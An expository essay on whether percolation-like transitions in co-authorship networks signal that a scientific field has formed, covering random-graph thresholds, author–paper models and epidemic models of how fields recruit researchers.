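# Phase transitions in co-authorship networks as signs that a scientific field has formed

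## Co-authorship networks and the idea that a field forms when they join up

A co-authorship network is a map of who has written scientific papers with whom. Each author is a point, or node, and a link joins two authors who have written at least one paper together. Researchers who study science quantitatively draw these networks from publication databases, usually for one discipline or topic at a time, to follow how groups of scientists grow and mix.

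Some researchers hold that a co-authorship network can show when a scientific field has formed. On this view, a new topic starts with a few groups that work separately. Once the groups share concepts and methods, their members begin to write papers together, and at some point the groups join into one large connected network. Bettencourt and Kaiser set out this idea in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008), a report for the US Department of Energy. They compared the joining to percolation, in which a porous material suddenly lets water through once enough of its pores connect.

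### A network built by hand

Suppose that a small new topic has so far produced six papers by ten people.

| Paper | Authors | Links it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada, Ben, Chen | Ada–Ben, Ada–Chen, Ben–Chen |
| 2 | Chen, Dora | Chen–Dora |
| 3 | Eli, Fay, Gus | Eli–Fay, Eli–Gus, Fay–Gus |
| 4 | Fay, Gus | none |
| 5 | Hana, Ivo | Hana–Ivo |
| 6 | Jun | none |

Paper 4 adds nothing to the network because Fay and Gus are already linked, and in the simplest kind of network two authors are either linked or not, however many papers they wrote together. Jun wrote alone and is a node without links.

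An author's degree is the number of different people they have co-authored with. Chen has degree 3, Ada, Ben, Eli, Fay and Gus have degree 2, Dora, Hana and Ivo have degree 1, and Jun has degree 0. These add up to 16, so the average degree of the 10 authors is 1.6. The average also equals twice the number of links (8) divided by the number of authors, because each link adds 1 to the degree of both people it joins.

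Papers 1 and 3 each produce a triangle because a paper links each of its authors to all the others. Network scientists call such a group a clique. A clique of n authors has n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 3 for three authors and 45 for ten, so team size strongly affects the average degree. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman counted an average of 173 collaborators per author in a database of high-energy physics that includes the very large experimental teams, and about 4 in an archive of high-energy theory, both for 1995 to 1999. This difference does not show that the experimenters' field was forty times better connected.

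A component is a set of authors who are all linked by chains of co-authorship. The ten authors form four components: Ada, Ben, Chen and Dora; Eli, Fay and Gus; Hana and Ivo; and Jun alone. The largest component contains 40 percent of the authors.

Now Dora and Eli write a seventh paper. It adds one link and raises the average degree only from 1.6 to 1.8, but it joins the two biggest components into one with seven members, or 70 percent of the authors. Ada can now reach Gus in four steps, through Chen, Dora and Eli. Whether components join depends on where links fall as well as how many there are. If Ada and Dora had written the seventh paper instead, the average degree would have risen by the same amount, but the components would have stayed as they were.

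A giant component holds a substantial share of all authors and keeps that share as the network grows, so containing seven authors out of ten is not enough to make a component giant. If the topic grew to a thousand authors and the largest component still had seven members, its share would drop to 0.7 percent.

Percolation is the sudden appearance of large-scale connection when the links in a system pass a certain density. In the standard physics model, each pair of neighbouring sites on a grid is joined by an open passage with probability p. At low p, only small pockets of sites are connected. Above a critical value of p, one connected cluster spans the grid. Bettencourt and Kaiser replace sites with authors, passages with co-authorships and p with the average degree. They rightly call the parallel imperfect. Each site on a grid has a fixed number of neighbours, and physicists study grids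 in the limit of infinite size, whereas a field is finite, gains authors every year and has some members with far more co-authors than others. Mathematicians can calculate where the threshold lies when links are placed at random, but researchers do not choose their co-authors at random.

### What a link records, and what it misses

Co-authorship records largely avoid two problems with the older method of mapping social networks, which was to interview people and ask who their contacts were. Newman points out that such surveys rarely reach a thousand people and that respondents differ in whom they count as a contact. In studies of schools, some children name one or two friends, while others claim all of their hundreds of schoolmates. Publication databases cover a million authors or more, and most co-authors have met. The exceptions are in the huge collaborations of experimental physics, where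 some members have never met.

The method relies on author names, which don't reliably identify people, and the resulting errors can change a network's components. Newman drew each network twice, once using surname and first initial only, which merges some people into one node, and once using surname and all initials, which splits others into several. In MEDLINE, a biomedical database, the first method gave about 1.09 million authors and the second about 1.52 million. Bettencourt and Kaiser kept only the first initial, so two strangers in separate groups who both publish as D. Smith would become a single node, joining their groups even though the groups never collaborated.

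The investigator also has to decide which papers belong to the field before drawing the network. Bettencourt and Kaiser used keyword and citation searches, which experts in each field then checked. A joint paper that the search misses adds no link to the network, even if it brought two of the field's groups together.

Bettencourt and Kaiser linked any two authors who had ever published together in the field, so components in their networks can merge but never split. Newman used a five-year window, in which old links drop out. Even in a network that keeps every link, the largest component's share of authors can fall. If five newcomers each published alone on the invented topic above, the seven connected authors would fall from 70 percent of the total to 47 percent. A rising share is therefore somewhat informative, because it means that groups are joining faster than new, separate ones appear.

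### From shared concepts to a giant component

In this account, co-authorship networks join up because groups come to share ideas. While a topic is new, each group has its own vocabulary and techniques, so writing a joint paper takes a good deal of translation. A concept or method that all the groups can use makes this easier. Members of different groups then write together, young researchers move between laboratories, the average degree rises, and components merge until one holds most of the authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser call this change in the network a topological transition. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, the journal version of the work on eight fields, describe the process as "cognitive and social unification" of efforts that began separately.

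The largest component's share of authors is expected to fall and then rise. After the first paper on a topic, the component contains every author. Its share drops as other groups start working independently, and rises again if co-authorship links those groups. A high share in the first year or two is therefore not evidence that a field has formed.

Using the network as an indicator means reasoning backwards, from the giant component to the shared concepts. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, propose that the transition might tell policymakers and scientists that a topic has become a full field of inquiry. Moody's *The Structure of a Social Science Collaboration Network* cites some independent support from the sociology of knowledge, in work that ties patterns of social interaction to the structure of ideas. But the backward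 inference is reliable only if little else can produce a giant component, and the 2008 report names another possible cause. Postdoctoral posts spread around the world in the second half of the twentieth century, and researchers who change institution every few years connect distant groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser offer this as a reason why very different fields should behave alike. It seems to me equally a reason for caution, because a postdoc who moves will link the old group to the new one whether or not anyone has found a unifying concept.

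They also concede that very large bodies of work that nobody would call a single field, such as all US patents or an entire preprint archive, can go through similar transitions, so a giant component is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* argues that most fields are almost fully connected from their earliest days, and that a giant component may seem to grow only because the early records are missing.

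Some researchers nonetheless still treat connection as a sign of maturity. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, reports that the largest component grew from 3.4 percent of authors in 1975 to 67.4 percent in 2025, and concludes that the area has crossed the threshold of a mature scientific community.

### What the idea owes to Price and Kuhn

The belief that science grows in regular ways came from Derek de Solla Price, a founder of the statistical study of publications. He observed that fields tend to grow exponentially at first and then level off. According to the foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, an expanded edition of his best-known book, science as a whole grew by five orders of magnitude in three centuries, and such growth must eventually saturate.

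De Solla Price (1965) also described how citations tie papers into clumps, with strong connections inside each clump and weak ones between them. A clump seemed to match the work of about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two, who often formed an "invisible college", an informal circle of specialists in touch with one another. A growth curve cannot show whether such circles ever join, because ten isolated groups that all double in size produce the same curve as one united group that doubles. The network measure is meant to show whether they have joined.

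Bettencourt and Kaiser took the distinction between discovery and invention from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. In their version, these are successive stages. Discovery involves a few people, often working independently, who disagree about what they have found. Invention comes when the explanatory or practical value of the finding becomes clear, a common framework (Kuhn's "paradigm") appears, and many researchers can adopt it and collaborate. Their example is oxygen. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have some claim to having discovered it in the 1770s, and the invention was Lavoisier's account of burning as combination with oxygen.

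In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn defines discoveries as novelties of fact and inventions as novelties of theory, but immediately calls the distinction "exceedingly artificial". His example is oxygen. Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he thought it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance chemists then believed burning bodies gave off. By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas, which Priestley never accepted. Kuhn treats finding that something exists and working out what it is as parts of one extended process, and considers any exact date for the discovery arbitrary.

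The two-stage sequence is Bettencourt and Kaiser's adaptation, and they intend the giant component to mark the second stage, invention. They say the moment of discovery is too messy to detect automatically, while invention is easier to measure and historians can trace the discovery back from it. The oxygen story also shows a problem with relying on co-authorship, since Lavoisier may have started on the work because of a hint from Priestley, and a hint leaves no link in the network. Bettencourt and Kaiser expect that informal exchanges, if anyone could record them, would show much the same pattern as joint papers.

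### Three meanings of "critical mass"

People who say that a field has reached critical mass may mean that its researchers form one community, that it can keep going without special help, or that it has begun to produce knowledge that will last. The phrase comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, so it properly describes the second claim. Each claim requires different evidence, so the three should have separate names.

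The co-authorship network can show whether a field is connected, meaning that it has a giant component. A field is self-sustaining if it recruits enough new researchers to replace those who leave. Checking this requires counts of people over time, and epidemic models express it as the number of new adopters that each adopter recruits. A field is successful if its results hold up and others can build on them, which somebody has to judge from the results themselves.

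A field can have any one of these properties without the others. An accumulating network keeps its giant component even after every member has retired. Rival schools may each train plenty of students but never write a paper together, so the field sustains itself while its network stays disconnected. People with hardly any co-authors can also do good work. Newman reports that the mathematician Lucien Godeaux wrote 644 papers, 643 of them alone.

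Success is the hardest to judge from publication records. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee, Goh and colleagues, 2010) treats a field's rise and fall as the result of both its scientific value and social coordination among scientists. A co-authorship network records only the coordination, and connected researchers can publish for years without advancing knowledge. *Knowledge and structures of scientific growth measurement of a cancer problem domain*, a study of researchers who worked on the enzyme reverse transcriptase in the early 1970s, likewise sets out to distinguish growth in knowledge from mere growth in the number of publications.

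### Why funders want an early sign

The Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) had a practical motive for supporting the 2008 report. OSTI asks on its website what would have happened if electricity had been discovered 20 years earlier, and describes its research as a way to save years or even decades by spreading knowledge faster. A funder who recognises a promising area while it is small can pay for the meetings, posts and joint projects that help it grow.

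The usual signs are poor guides at that stage. Citations take time to accumulate, the vocabulary of a new topic has not settled, and a burst of fashionable terms may reflect hype. Bettencourt and Kaiser remark that most new directions are red herrings. Co-authorship is attractive because measuring it requires no judgement about the content of the papers, though the same is true of other structural measures. In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026) look for separate communities merging among the papers that a field cites together. They offer their measure as a description of emergence in retrospect, whereas a funder needs the sign beforehand.

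Funders of AI safety research face the same choice on a small scale. They must decide whether to support new groups, connect existing ones or leave an area to grow by itself. Interpretability, which tries to explain how trained AI models work internally, and agent foundations, which is mainly mathematical research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, both depend on these decisions. Knowing whether an area's co-authorship network is connected would help funders decide whether to connect existing groups. But a connected network would not show that the area could survive the loss of a major grant, or that its results were right.

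Using the measure to guide decisions is also risky. In the invented network, a grant that paid Dora and Eli to write a paper together would have raised the largest component's share of authors from 40 to 70 percent, regardless of what the paper contained.

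## When random collaborations produce a giant component

A co-authorship network can form a giant component by chance. If enough links fall at random between authors who share no ideas, small components merge into one that contains a large part of the field. Interpreting a real network requires knowing how many links this takes, because a giant component that chance alone would produce is weak evidence that a field's groups have found common concepts.

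### Links placed at random

Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, solved the simplest case. They began with a fixed number of nodes and no links, then added links one at a time, with every unlinked pair equally likely to get the next one. In a network of N authors with average degree c, any given pair has a link with probability c/(N − 1).

Suppose someone picks an author and lists all the co-authors, then all of their co-authors, and so on. While the list is short compared with the field, the same person rarely appears twice, and each person adds an average of c new names. If c is less than 1, the expected length of the list is 1 + c + c² + c³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − c), or 2 authors at c = 0.5 and 10 at c = 0.9. Above c = 1 the sum has no limit, and the list can keep growing until it includes a large part of the field. The threshold is therefore an average degree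 of 1, or N/2 links among N authors.

A similar argument gives the size of the giant component. Let P be its share of all authors. An author joins it through a particular colleague only if the two have a link, which has probability c/(N − 1), and the colleague belongs to the component, which has probability P. The chance of not joining through that colleague is 1 − cP/(N − 1). The chance of not joining through any of the N − 1 colleagues is this number multiplied by itself N − 1 times, which approaches exp(−cP) in a large network. But the chance of not joining is also 1 − P, so

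P = 1 − exp(−cP).

P = 0 always solves this equation. Plotting the right-hand side against P shows when there is another solution. The curve leaves zero with slope c and then flattens. If c is 1 or less, the curve stays below the line y = P, so there is no other solution. If c is greater than 1, the curve first rises above the line and then crosses it once, at the value of P that gives the size of the giant component.

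| Average degree c | Giant component's share of authors |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

The non-zero solution is easy to overlook. *The Giant Component*, Spencer's survey for the fiftieth anniversary of Erdős and Rényi's paper, traces the equation to Francis Galton's 1873 question about the extinction of surnames. Galton and Henry Watson found only the solution in which every family line dies out, and wrongly concluded that all surnames must eventually disappear.

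Above the threshold, the largest component's share of the network rises continuously from zero, at first by about 2 percentage points for every 0.01 added to the average degree. The way the largest component grows with the network's size, N, changes abruptly at the threshold, which Erdős and Rényi called a double jump. Its size increases with the logarithm of N below the threshold, with N^(2/3) at the threshold, and in proportion to N above it.

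The rise is steep because larger components are more likely to gain links. The chance that a new link joins two components is proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of author pairs that could connect them. For the same reason, two giant components can't coexist for long. If each held 30 percent of the authors, every new random link would have an 18 percent chance of joining them. So if two large schools in a real field stay separate, their members must be avoiding each other or have little occasion to meet.

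A giant component also falls well short of connecting everyone. Erdős and Rényi had shown earlier that a random network becomes fully connected only when the average degree reaches about the natural logarithm of the number of authors, which is 6.9 for a thousand authors.

### What happens in a field of ordinary size

These results are exact only as N goes to infinity, but a large finite network comes close to them. Spencer describes a computer run with a million nodes. At 400,000 links, an average degree of 0.8, the largest component had 168 members. At 600,000 links, an average degree of 1.2, it had 309,433 members, or 31 percent of all nodes, as the formula predicts.

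In smaller networks, the transition spreads over a range of average degrees whose width is proportional to N^(−1/3). Within this range, the outcome varies from one run to the next. Another of Spencer's runs followed 100,000 nodes through the transition. At an average degree of about 1.04, the two largest components had roughly 2,500 and 1,850 members, so neither dominated. Adding about 1,100 links, an increase of 2 percent, merged the five largest components. The largest component then had about 9,100 members, and the second largest had fewer than 500.

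At the threshold, the largest component also contains approximately N^(−1/3) of all authors, up to a constant factor. This share is 0.01 for a million authors, 0.1 for a thousand and about 0.25 for sixty. Many fields were tiny when their networks joined up. In *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser studied seven fields and put the transition at 60 authors for research on scrapie and prions, and at between 79 and 178 for string theory, cosmic inflation, quantum computing and cosmic strings. A random network with 60 nodes has no sharp threshold. At an average degree of 1, its largest component might well hold a quarter of the nodes, and a couple of chance links could double that. Only sustainability science and nanotechnology, with more than 5,000 authors each at the transition, were big enough for the mathematical threshold to be reasonably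 distinct.

### Authors with unequal numbers of co-authors

Erdős and Rényi suggested that their model might be a simplified picture of how railway, road or electricity networks grow, but added that a model of a real network should replace the assumption that every link is equally likely with something more realistic. Co-authorship networks differ from their model in that a few scientists have far more co-authors than the rest, whereas nearly everyone in the model has close to the average number.

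Molloy and Reed (1995), in *A Critical Point for Random Graphs with a Given Degree Sequence*, allowed any mixture of degrees. They fixed how many links each node has and made every network with those degrees equally likely. To find the threshold, follow a random link to the author at its far end. This author probably has more co-authors than average, because someone with ten links is at the end of ten times as many links as someone with one. An author of degree k offers k − 1 ways onward, since the arriving link is already used. Averaged over all links, the number of ways onward is

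(mean of k² − mean of k) / mean of k.

The component can keep growing only if this number exceeds 1, so the mean squared degree must exceed twice the mean degree. Newman, Strogatz and Watts derived the same condition by another method in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*. In their more intuitive version, a giant component exists if authors have, on average, more people two steps away than one step away.

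The average degree alone doesn't determine whether a field has a giant component, even when links are otherwise random. For example, two large fields can both have an average degree of 1.4. In the first, 60 percent of authors have one co-author and 40 percent have two. The mean squared degree is 2.2, below the required 2.8, so there is no giant component. In the second, 90 percent have one co-author and 10 percent have five. The mean squared degree is 3.4, so there is a giant component.

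Authors who only publish alone also complicate the average. They lower the mean degree and the mean squared degree by the same factor, so the ratio of the two doesn't change. Adding a thousand solitary authors to a field of a thousand halves the average degree and any giant component's share of all authors, but doesn't affect whether a giant component exists.

Molloy and Reed's proof covers only networks of N nodes in which no node has more than roughly N^(1/4) links, which is 10 in a network of 10,000. Many scientists have more co-authors than that. The restriction matters because the formula can fail without it. In Molloy and Reed's example, nodes with about √N links each connect nearly the whole network, but their share of all nodes shrinks to zero as N grows, so the formula, applied to the limiting proportions, indicates no giant component.

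Unequal degrees also make the threshold less sharp. *The scaling window for a random graph with a given degree sequence* (Hatami and Molloy, 2009) shows that the width of the zone is proportional to R^(2/3), where R depends on the cubes of the degrees. Molloy's talk of the same title adds that the size of the largest component within the zone is inversely proportional to R^(1/3). If a few very well-connected authors raise R eightfold, the zone becomes four times as wide and the largest component inside it half as big.

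### Papers as the source of links

Both models add links one at a time, but scientists add them in batches. A paper with five authors creates ten links, one between each pair, although four would be enough to connect all five people. Newman and colleagues therefore modelled authors and papers as two kinds of node and linked each author to their papers. They kept the real numbers of papers per author and authors per paper, and otherwise assigned authors to papers at random.

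Let m be the number of papers an author has written and n the number of authors on a paper. Growth of a component now takes two steps. From a paper, move to one of its authors and count the author's other papers. The average is

paper factor = mean of m(m − 1) / mean of m.

From an author, move to one of his or her papers and count the other people on it. The average is

team factor = mean of n(n − 1) / mean of n.

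The formulas weight prolific authors and large papers more heavily because a random step is more likely to land on them. The team factor is the average number of other authors on a paper reached through one of its authors, and the paper factor is the average number of further papers each of those other authors leads to. The product of the two factors is therefore the average number of new papers that each paper leads to, and a giant component appears when it is greater than 1.

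Suppose that 80 percent of a field's authors have written one paper in it and 20 percent have written two. The mean of m(m − 1) is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the mean of m is 1.2, so the paper factor is 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. If every paper has three authors, the team factor is 2. The product of the two factors is then 2/3, which is below 1, so there is no giant component. The table shows what happens if teams get larger and nothing else changes.

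| Authors per paper | Papers per 1,000 authors | Average degree | Product of the factors | Giant component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 2.4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 300 | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 240 | 4.8 | 4/3 | 62% |
| 6 | 200 | 6.0 | 5/3 | 81% |

The field reaches the threshold at exactly four authors per paper, and with five, 62 percent of authors belong to one component. This happens even though no author has written more papers, the field has produced 40 percent fewer papers than it did with three-author teams, and no new concept has made it easier for groups to communicate. A larger typical team is enough to produce the transition that Bettencourt and Kaiser associate with shared ideas. Teams might grow because of changes in equipment, funding rules or authorship conventions.

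A few papers with very many authors can have the same effect. If every paper in this field had two authors, the team factor would be 1 and the product 1/3. If one paper in a hundred had fifty authors instead, the team factor would rise to 10.7 and the product to 3.6. In a large enough field, these consortium papers would create a giant component even though pairs still wrote 99 papers in 100.

If a literature search finds only a random fraction q of the papers, the product is multiplied by q. The field with five-author papers would lose its giant component if the search missed more than a quarter of them. *The theory of percolation on hypergraphs* (Bianconi and Dorogovtsev, 2023) covers groups of any size and kind, and shows that networks with an extreme spread of group sizes are much harder to break up in this way. If the mean squared group size has no upper limit, a giant component survives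 the random loss of almost any share of the groups. So a field with some enormous collaborations will look connected even in a poor sample, while one with small teams may look fragmented only because the search was too narrow.

Newman and colleagues' derivation uses the methods of physics. van der Hofstad, Komjáthy and Vadon (2019), in *Phase transition in random intersection graphs with communities*, later proved rigorously that such a transition exists. They give authors and articles as a leading example, and they let each group have any pattern of internal links as long as its members are connected. The pattern doesn't change which authors are in each component, but it can greatly change the average degree. For example, counting each four-author paper in the table as a chain of three links, on the grounds that not everybody on it worked closely together, would lower the threshold from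 an average degree of 3.6 to 1.8.

### Why the critical degree differs between fields

Three simple models give critical average degrees of 1, 1.8 and 3.6, so there is no reason to expect the same value in every real field. Bettencourt and Kaiser's measured values do vary about threefold across fields.

| Field | Authors at the transition | Average degree at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | 79 | 1.24 |
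| Cosmic inflation | 121 | 1.59 |
| Cosmic strings | 178 | 1.67 |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 2.20 |
| Scrapie and prions | 60 | 2.86 |
| Sustainability science | 5,054 | 2.98 |
| Nanotechnology | 5,605 | 3.97 |

In the random author–paper network, the average degree is the mean number of papers per author multiplied by the team factor. At the threshold, the team factor is 1 divided by the paper factor, so the critical degree is the square of the mean of m divided by the mean of m(m − 1), where m is the number of papers an author has written. Team size affects the critical degree only indirectly, by changing how many papers authors must write for a giant component to form. With three authors per paper, a third of the authors must write a second paper, and the critical degree is 2.7. With ten authors per paper, 6 percent are enough, and the critical degree is 9.5. Fields with large teams reach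 the threshold while most of their authors have written only one paper, but those authors already have many co-authors.

This fits the order of the table fairly well. The three lowest values belong to branches of theoretical physics, where teams are usually small, and the highest belongs to nanotechnology, which depends on laboratories. In Molloy and Reed's model, by contrast, any average degree above 2 guarantees a giant component. The four fields at the bottom of the table all passed an average degree of 2 without forming one, presumably because so many of their links were within teams, between people who were already connected.

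Very productive authors lower the critical degree. If 90 percent of authors write one paper and 10 percent write five, the formula gives 0.98. The critical degree also depends on who counts as an author. Newman and colleagues consider a case where both papers per author and authors per paper follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when names are assigned to papers at random. The critical degree is then 1, as in Erdős and Rényi's model, but the network includes people who have written nothing. If papers have four authors on average, 78 percent of the people in the network have no papers at the threshold, and excluding them would raise the critical degree to 4.5.

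Bettencourt and Kaiser also estimated each critical degree from a fitted relation between links and authors. This gave lower values than their measurements, such as 0.83 against 1.67 for cosmic strings and 1.50 against 2.98 for sustainability science. They attribute the gap to a poor fit while fields are small. Part of the gap may arise because their formula divides links by authors, which gives half the average degree. Doubling the estimates gives 1.66 and 3.00 for these two fields and brings six of the seven estimates closer to the measurements. The estimate for scrapie and prions gets much worse, so the formula can't explain the whole gap.

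This is consistent with Bettencourt and Kaiser, who expect the critical degree to differ between fields, as freezing points differ between liquids, and base their claim of a common transition on the critical exponents. But it means that a funder can't apply one field's threshold to another. The funder also can't judge how far a field is from forming a giant component from its average degree without knowing team sizes and papers per author.

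### How real collaboration departs from chance

The author–paper model assumes random mixing, so who joins a paper does not depend on past collaborations, research topic or location. Newman and colleagues tested this assumption by calculating what random assignment would produce given each real network's numbers of papers and authors. They compared the predicted and actual values of the average degree and the clustering coefficient, which is the probability that two people who share a co-author have also written together.

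| Network | Average degree, actual | Average degree, random | Clustering, actual | Clustering, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics preprints | 9.27 | 16.74 | 0.452 | 0.192 |
| Biomedicine (MEDLINE) | 16.93 | 18.02 | 0.088 | 0.042 |
| Company directors | 14.44 | 14.53 | 0.588 | 0.590 |

Physicists had little more than half the co-authors that the random model predicts. Newman and colleagues think scientists probably write repeatedly with the same people, so that many papers add no new links. They also suggest the extra clustering may arise because scientists introduce their collaborators to one another.

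The threshold is higher when the same teams write together repeatedly. In the example above, suppose half of the authors with two papers wrote both with the same team. Those teams would be cut off from everyone else, the paper factor for the remaining authors would drop from 1/3 to 1/5, and papers would need six authors instead of four for the network to reach the threshold. The standard calculation would therefore predict a giant component too early. Short loops of acquaintance cause a similar error. Bianconi and Dorogovtsev note that their equations are exact only in networks where such loops are rare, and approximate for most real networks.

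Agreement on averages doesn't prove that people mix at random. The company directors match the model almost perfectly in the table, yet the model predicts too few boards that share directors with very many or very few other boards. Directors who sit on many boards tend to sit with others who do the same. A similar preference among prolific scientists would shift the threshold, in a direction that is hard to guess. *Nonmonotonic percolation threshold in correlated networks and hypergraphs* (2026) examines networks in which the number of groups a member belongs to is correlated with the size of those groups, and reports that the threshold does not consistently rise or fall as correlations change.

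Even a mild preference about whom to connect can shift the threshold substantially. Spencer describes a variant of Erdős and Rényi's process in which two random pairs are drawn at each step, and only the pair whose component sizes have the smaller product is linked. The giant component then appears at an average degree of about 1.77 instead of 1. Scientists don't follow this rule, but the giant component would be similarly delayed in a field whose newcomers mostly start small groups.

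Newman and colleagues recommend using the random network as a null model and learning from how real networks differ from it. For a scientific field, this would mean calculating the paper factor and the team factor from its publications each year, counting repeated teams once. If the product of the two factors had been well above 1 for several years before the groups joined, something had kept them apart, and a new shared concept would be one possible reason they connected. If they joined as soon as the product passed 1, random mixing would be enough to explain the timing, and the question would be why authors had started to write more papers or work in larger teams.

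## Epidemic models fitted to counts of authors

Since the 1960s, researchers have adapted epidemic models to science by treating an idea or topic as the infection and the people who publish on it as infected. A disease persists only if each case leads to at least one more on average. Researchers can use the models to study whether a field similarly recruits enough people to sustain itself, which co-authorship networks don't show.

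### Goffman's epidemics of ideas

William Goffman, a mathematician in Cleveland, and his medical colleague Vaun Newill proposed one of the first such models in 1964. They divided a population into three groups: infectives, who hold an idea; susceptibles, who could catch it; and removals, who have dropped out of the process (Harmon 2008, *Remembering William Goffman*). A book or journal can carry the idea from one person to another, and a reader who rejects it counts as immune. Differential equations give the rate at which people move between the groups. Goffman and Newill called the spread an epidemic when an abnormally large number of people had taken up the idea.

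In 1966 Goffman applied the scheme to research on mast cells, which take part in allergic reactions. He had a complete bibliography of the subject from 1877, when Paul Ehrlich discovered the cells, to 1963. Anyone who had written on mast cells counted as an infective until one year after their last paper on the topic, when they became a removal. Output was small and sporadic until the Second World War, then reached epidemic proportions, and Goffman projected that it would keep rising. He considered the method completely general.

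An abnormal rise in the number of authors shows that interest grew, but not that it spread from one author to another, since more laboratories or more money could have produced the same rise. The mathematics of epidemics can be applied to many mechanisms of spreading, but Daley and Kendall warned in *Epidemics and Rumours* that even the qualitative results may differ from what the comparison with disease suggests. In their model of rumours, for example, people may stop spreading the news when they meet someone who already knows it, whereas patients don't recover by meeting other patients.

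### How Feynman diagrams spread

To check whether contagion is the right mechanism, researchers need a case in which they know who learned from whom, such as the spread of Feynman diagrams. Physicists use these line drawings to keep track of the terms in calculations of how particles interact. An eighth-order calculation in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, has nearly a thousand terms, so the diagrams made much new work possible after Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson introduced them in the late 1940s.

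Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted several epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The historian David Kaiser, a member of the team, had used letters, preprints, lecture notes and interviews to reconstruct the contacts between early users. The team counted adopters by going page by page through each country's main physics journal, from 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union. Searching citations would not have worked, because many early authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and later ones used the diagrams without citing either.

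The simplest model, SIR, has susceptible, infected (adopter) and recovered groups, and a susceptible person becomes an adopter immediately on contact with one. The SEI model adds an exposed group, whose members are still learning the technique, and drops recovery. The SEIZ model also includes skeptics (Z), who compete with adopters for the same susceptible people. Lev Landau, for example, was a skeptic who kept Feynman diagrams out of his Moscow seminar. Each model gives a reproductive number, R0, which is the average number of people an adopter recruits when nearly everyone is still susceptible.

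| Model | R0, United States | R0, Japan | R0, Soviet Union | Average error per US data point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 12 | 50 | 6 | 2.8 authors |
| SEI | 38 | 150 | 53 | 2.0 authors |
| SEIZ | 18 | 75 | 19 | 1.5 authors |

Japan comes first in every model, which fits the history. Japanese theorists founded a national group with its own newsletter in 1948, and from 1949 the university system expanded tenfold, which let young physicists carry the technique to new institutions. In the SEI and SEIZ fits, estimated recruitment of susceptible people was about four times higher in the United States than in Japan, consistent with the boom in American physics training. In the Soviet Union, where the Cold War had cut off informal contact with American physicists, adoption sped up only after meetings resumed in 1955. The researchers knew this history when they chose the models, so the comparison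 was not a blind test, and they preferred SEIZ partly because it included effects they knew to be important.

The R0 values depend heavily on the choice of model. For the same data, the highest estimate is three times the lowest for both the United States and Japan, and nine times the lowest for the Soviet Union. The models fit almost equally well for Japan and the Soviet Union, so there is little reason in the data to choose one estimate over another for those countries.

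R0 is large mostly because of how long adopters are estimated to stay active, which six years of data can hardly be used to estimate. In both models with an exposed group, the best fit for the United States had an exit rate of 0.025 per year, the lowest the search allowed, which means an average stay of 40 years. If the search had allowed an average stay of 80 years and the other fitted values had not changed, the SEI model's estimate of R0 would have risen from 38 to about 79. Feynman and Dyson, however, had both moved to other subjects by 1953. The data also favoured long stays because the published fitting formula compares the model's current adopters with a count that appears to be cumulative, and such a count cannot fall when people leave.

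The fits had other weaknesses. The SEI model gave a learning period of about half a year in Japan and the Soviet Union, although graduate students with several years of training wrote most of the papers. Solutions fitted equally well whether skeptics or adopters had the higher R0, so the researchers excluded those in which skeptics did because the diagrams had come into wide use.

The best evidence for contagion in this case is Kaiser's reconstruction. Practically every adopter had dealt repeatedly with other adopters before using Feynman diagrams in print, and the historians found only one case of physicists learning the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone. The growth curves are consistent with spread through personal contact but could not have established it.

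### The SEIR equations

In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) extended the method from one technique to six fields. Most fields have no record of who taught whom, so the model uses numbers of authors. It divides N people into susceptible (S), exposed (E), infected (I), who are publishing on the topic, and recovered (R), who have stopped. Four equations give the yearly change in each group.

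dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

New susceptible people, such as graduate students, arrive at rate Λ for each person in the population. They leave the susceptible group when they meet an adopter. The contact rate β is the number of effective contacts an adopter has per year, and a fraction S/N of these are with susceptible people. For some fields, the researchers replaced ΛN with a fixed number of arrivals per year.

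dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

The same people now enter the exposed group, where they learn the topic before publishing. This apprenticeship lasts an average of 1/κ years if they learn on their own, but repeated contact with adopters, at rate ρ, can shorten it.

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

Exposed people become adopters when they start to publish, and stay active for an average of 1/γ years.

dR/dt = γI

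Everyone who stops publishing on the topic joins the recovered group and does not return.

An adopter makes β effective contacts a year for 1/γ years. At the start nearly all of these contacts are with susceptible people, so each adopter eventually recruits R0 = β/γ people. Nobody in this model drops out during training, so a longer apprenticeship delays the field's growth but does not change R0.

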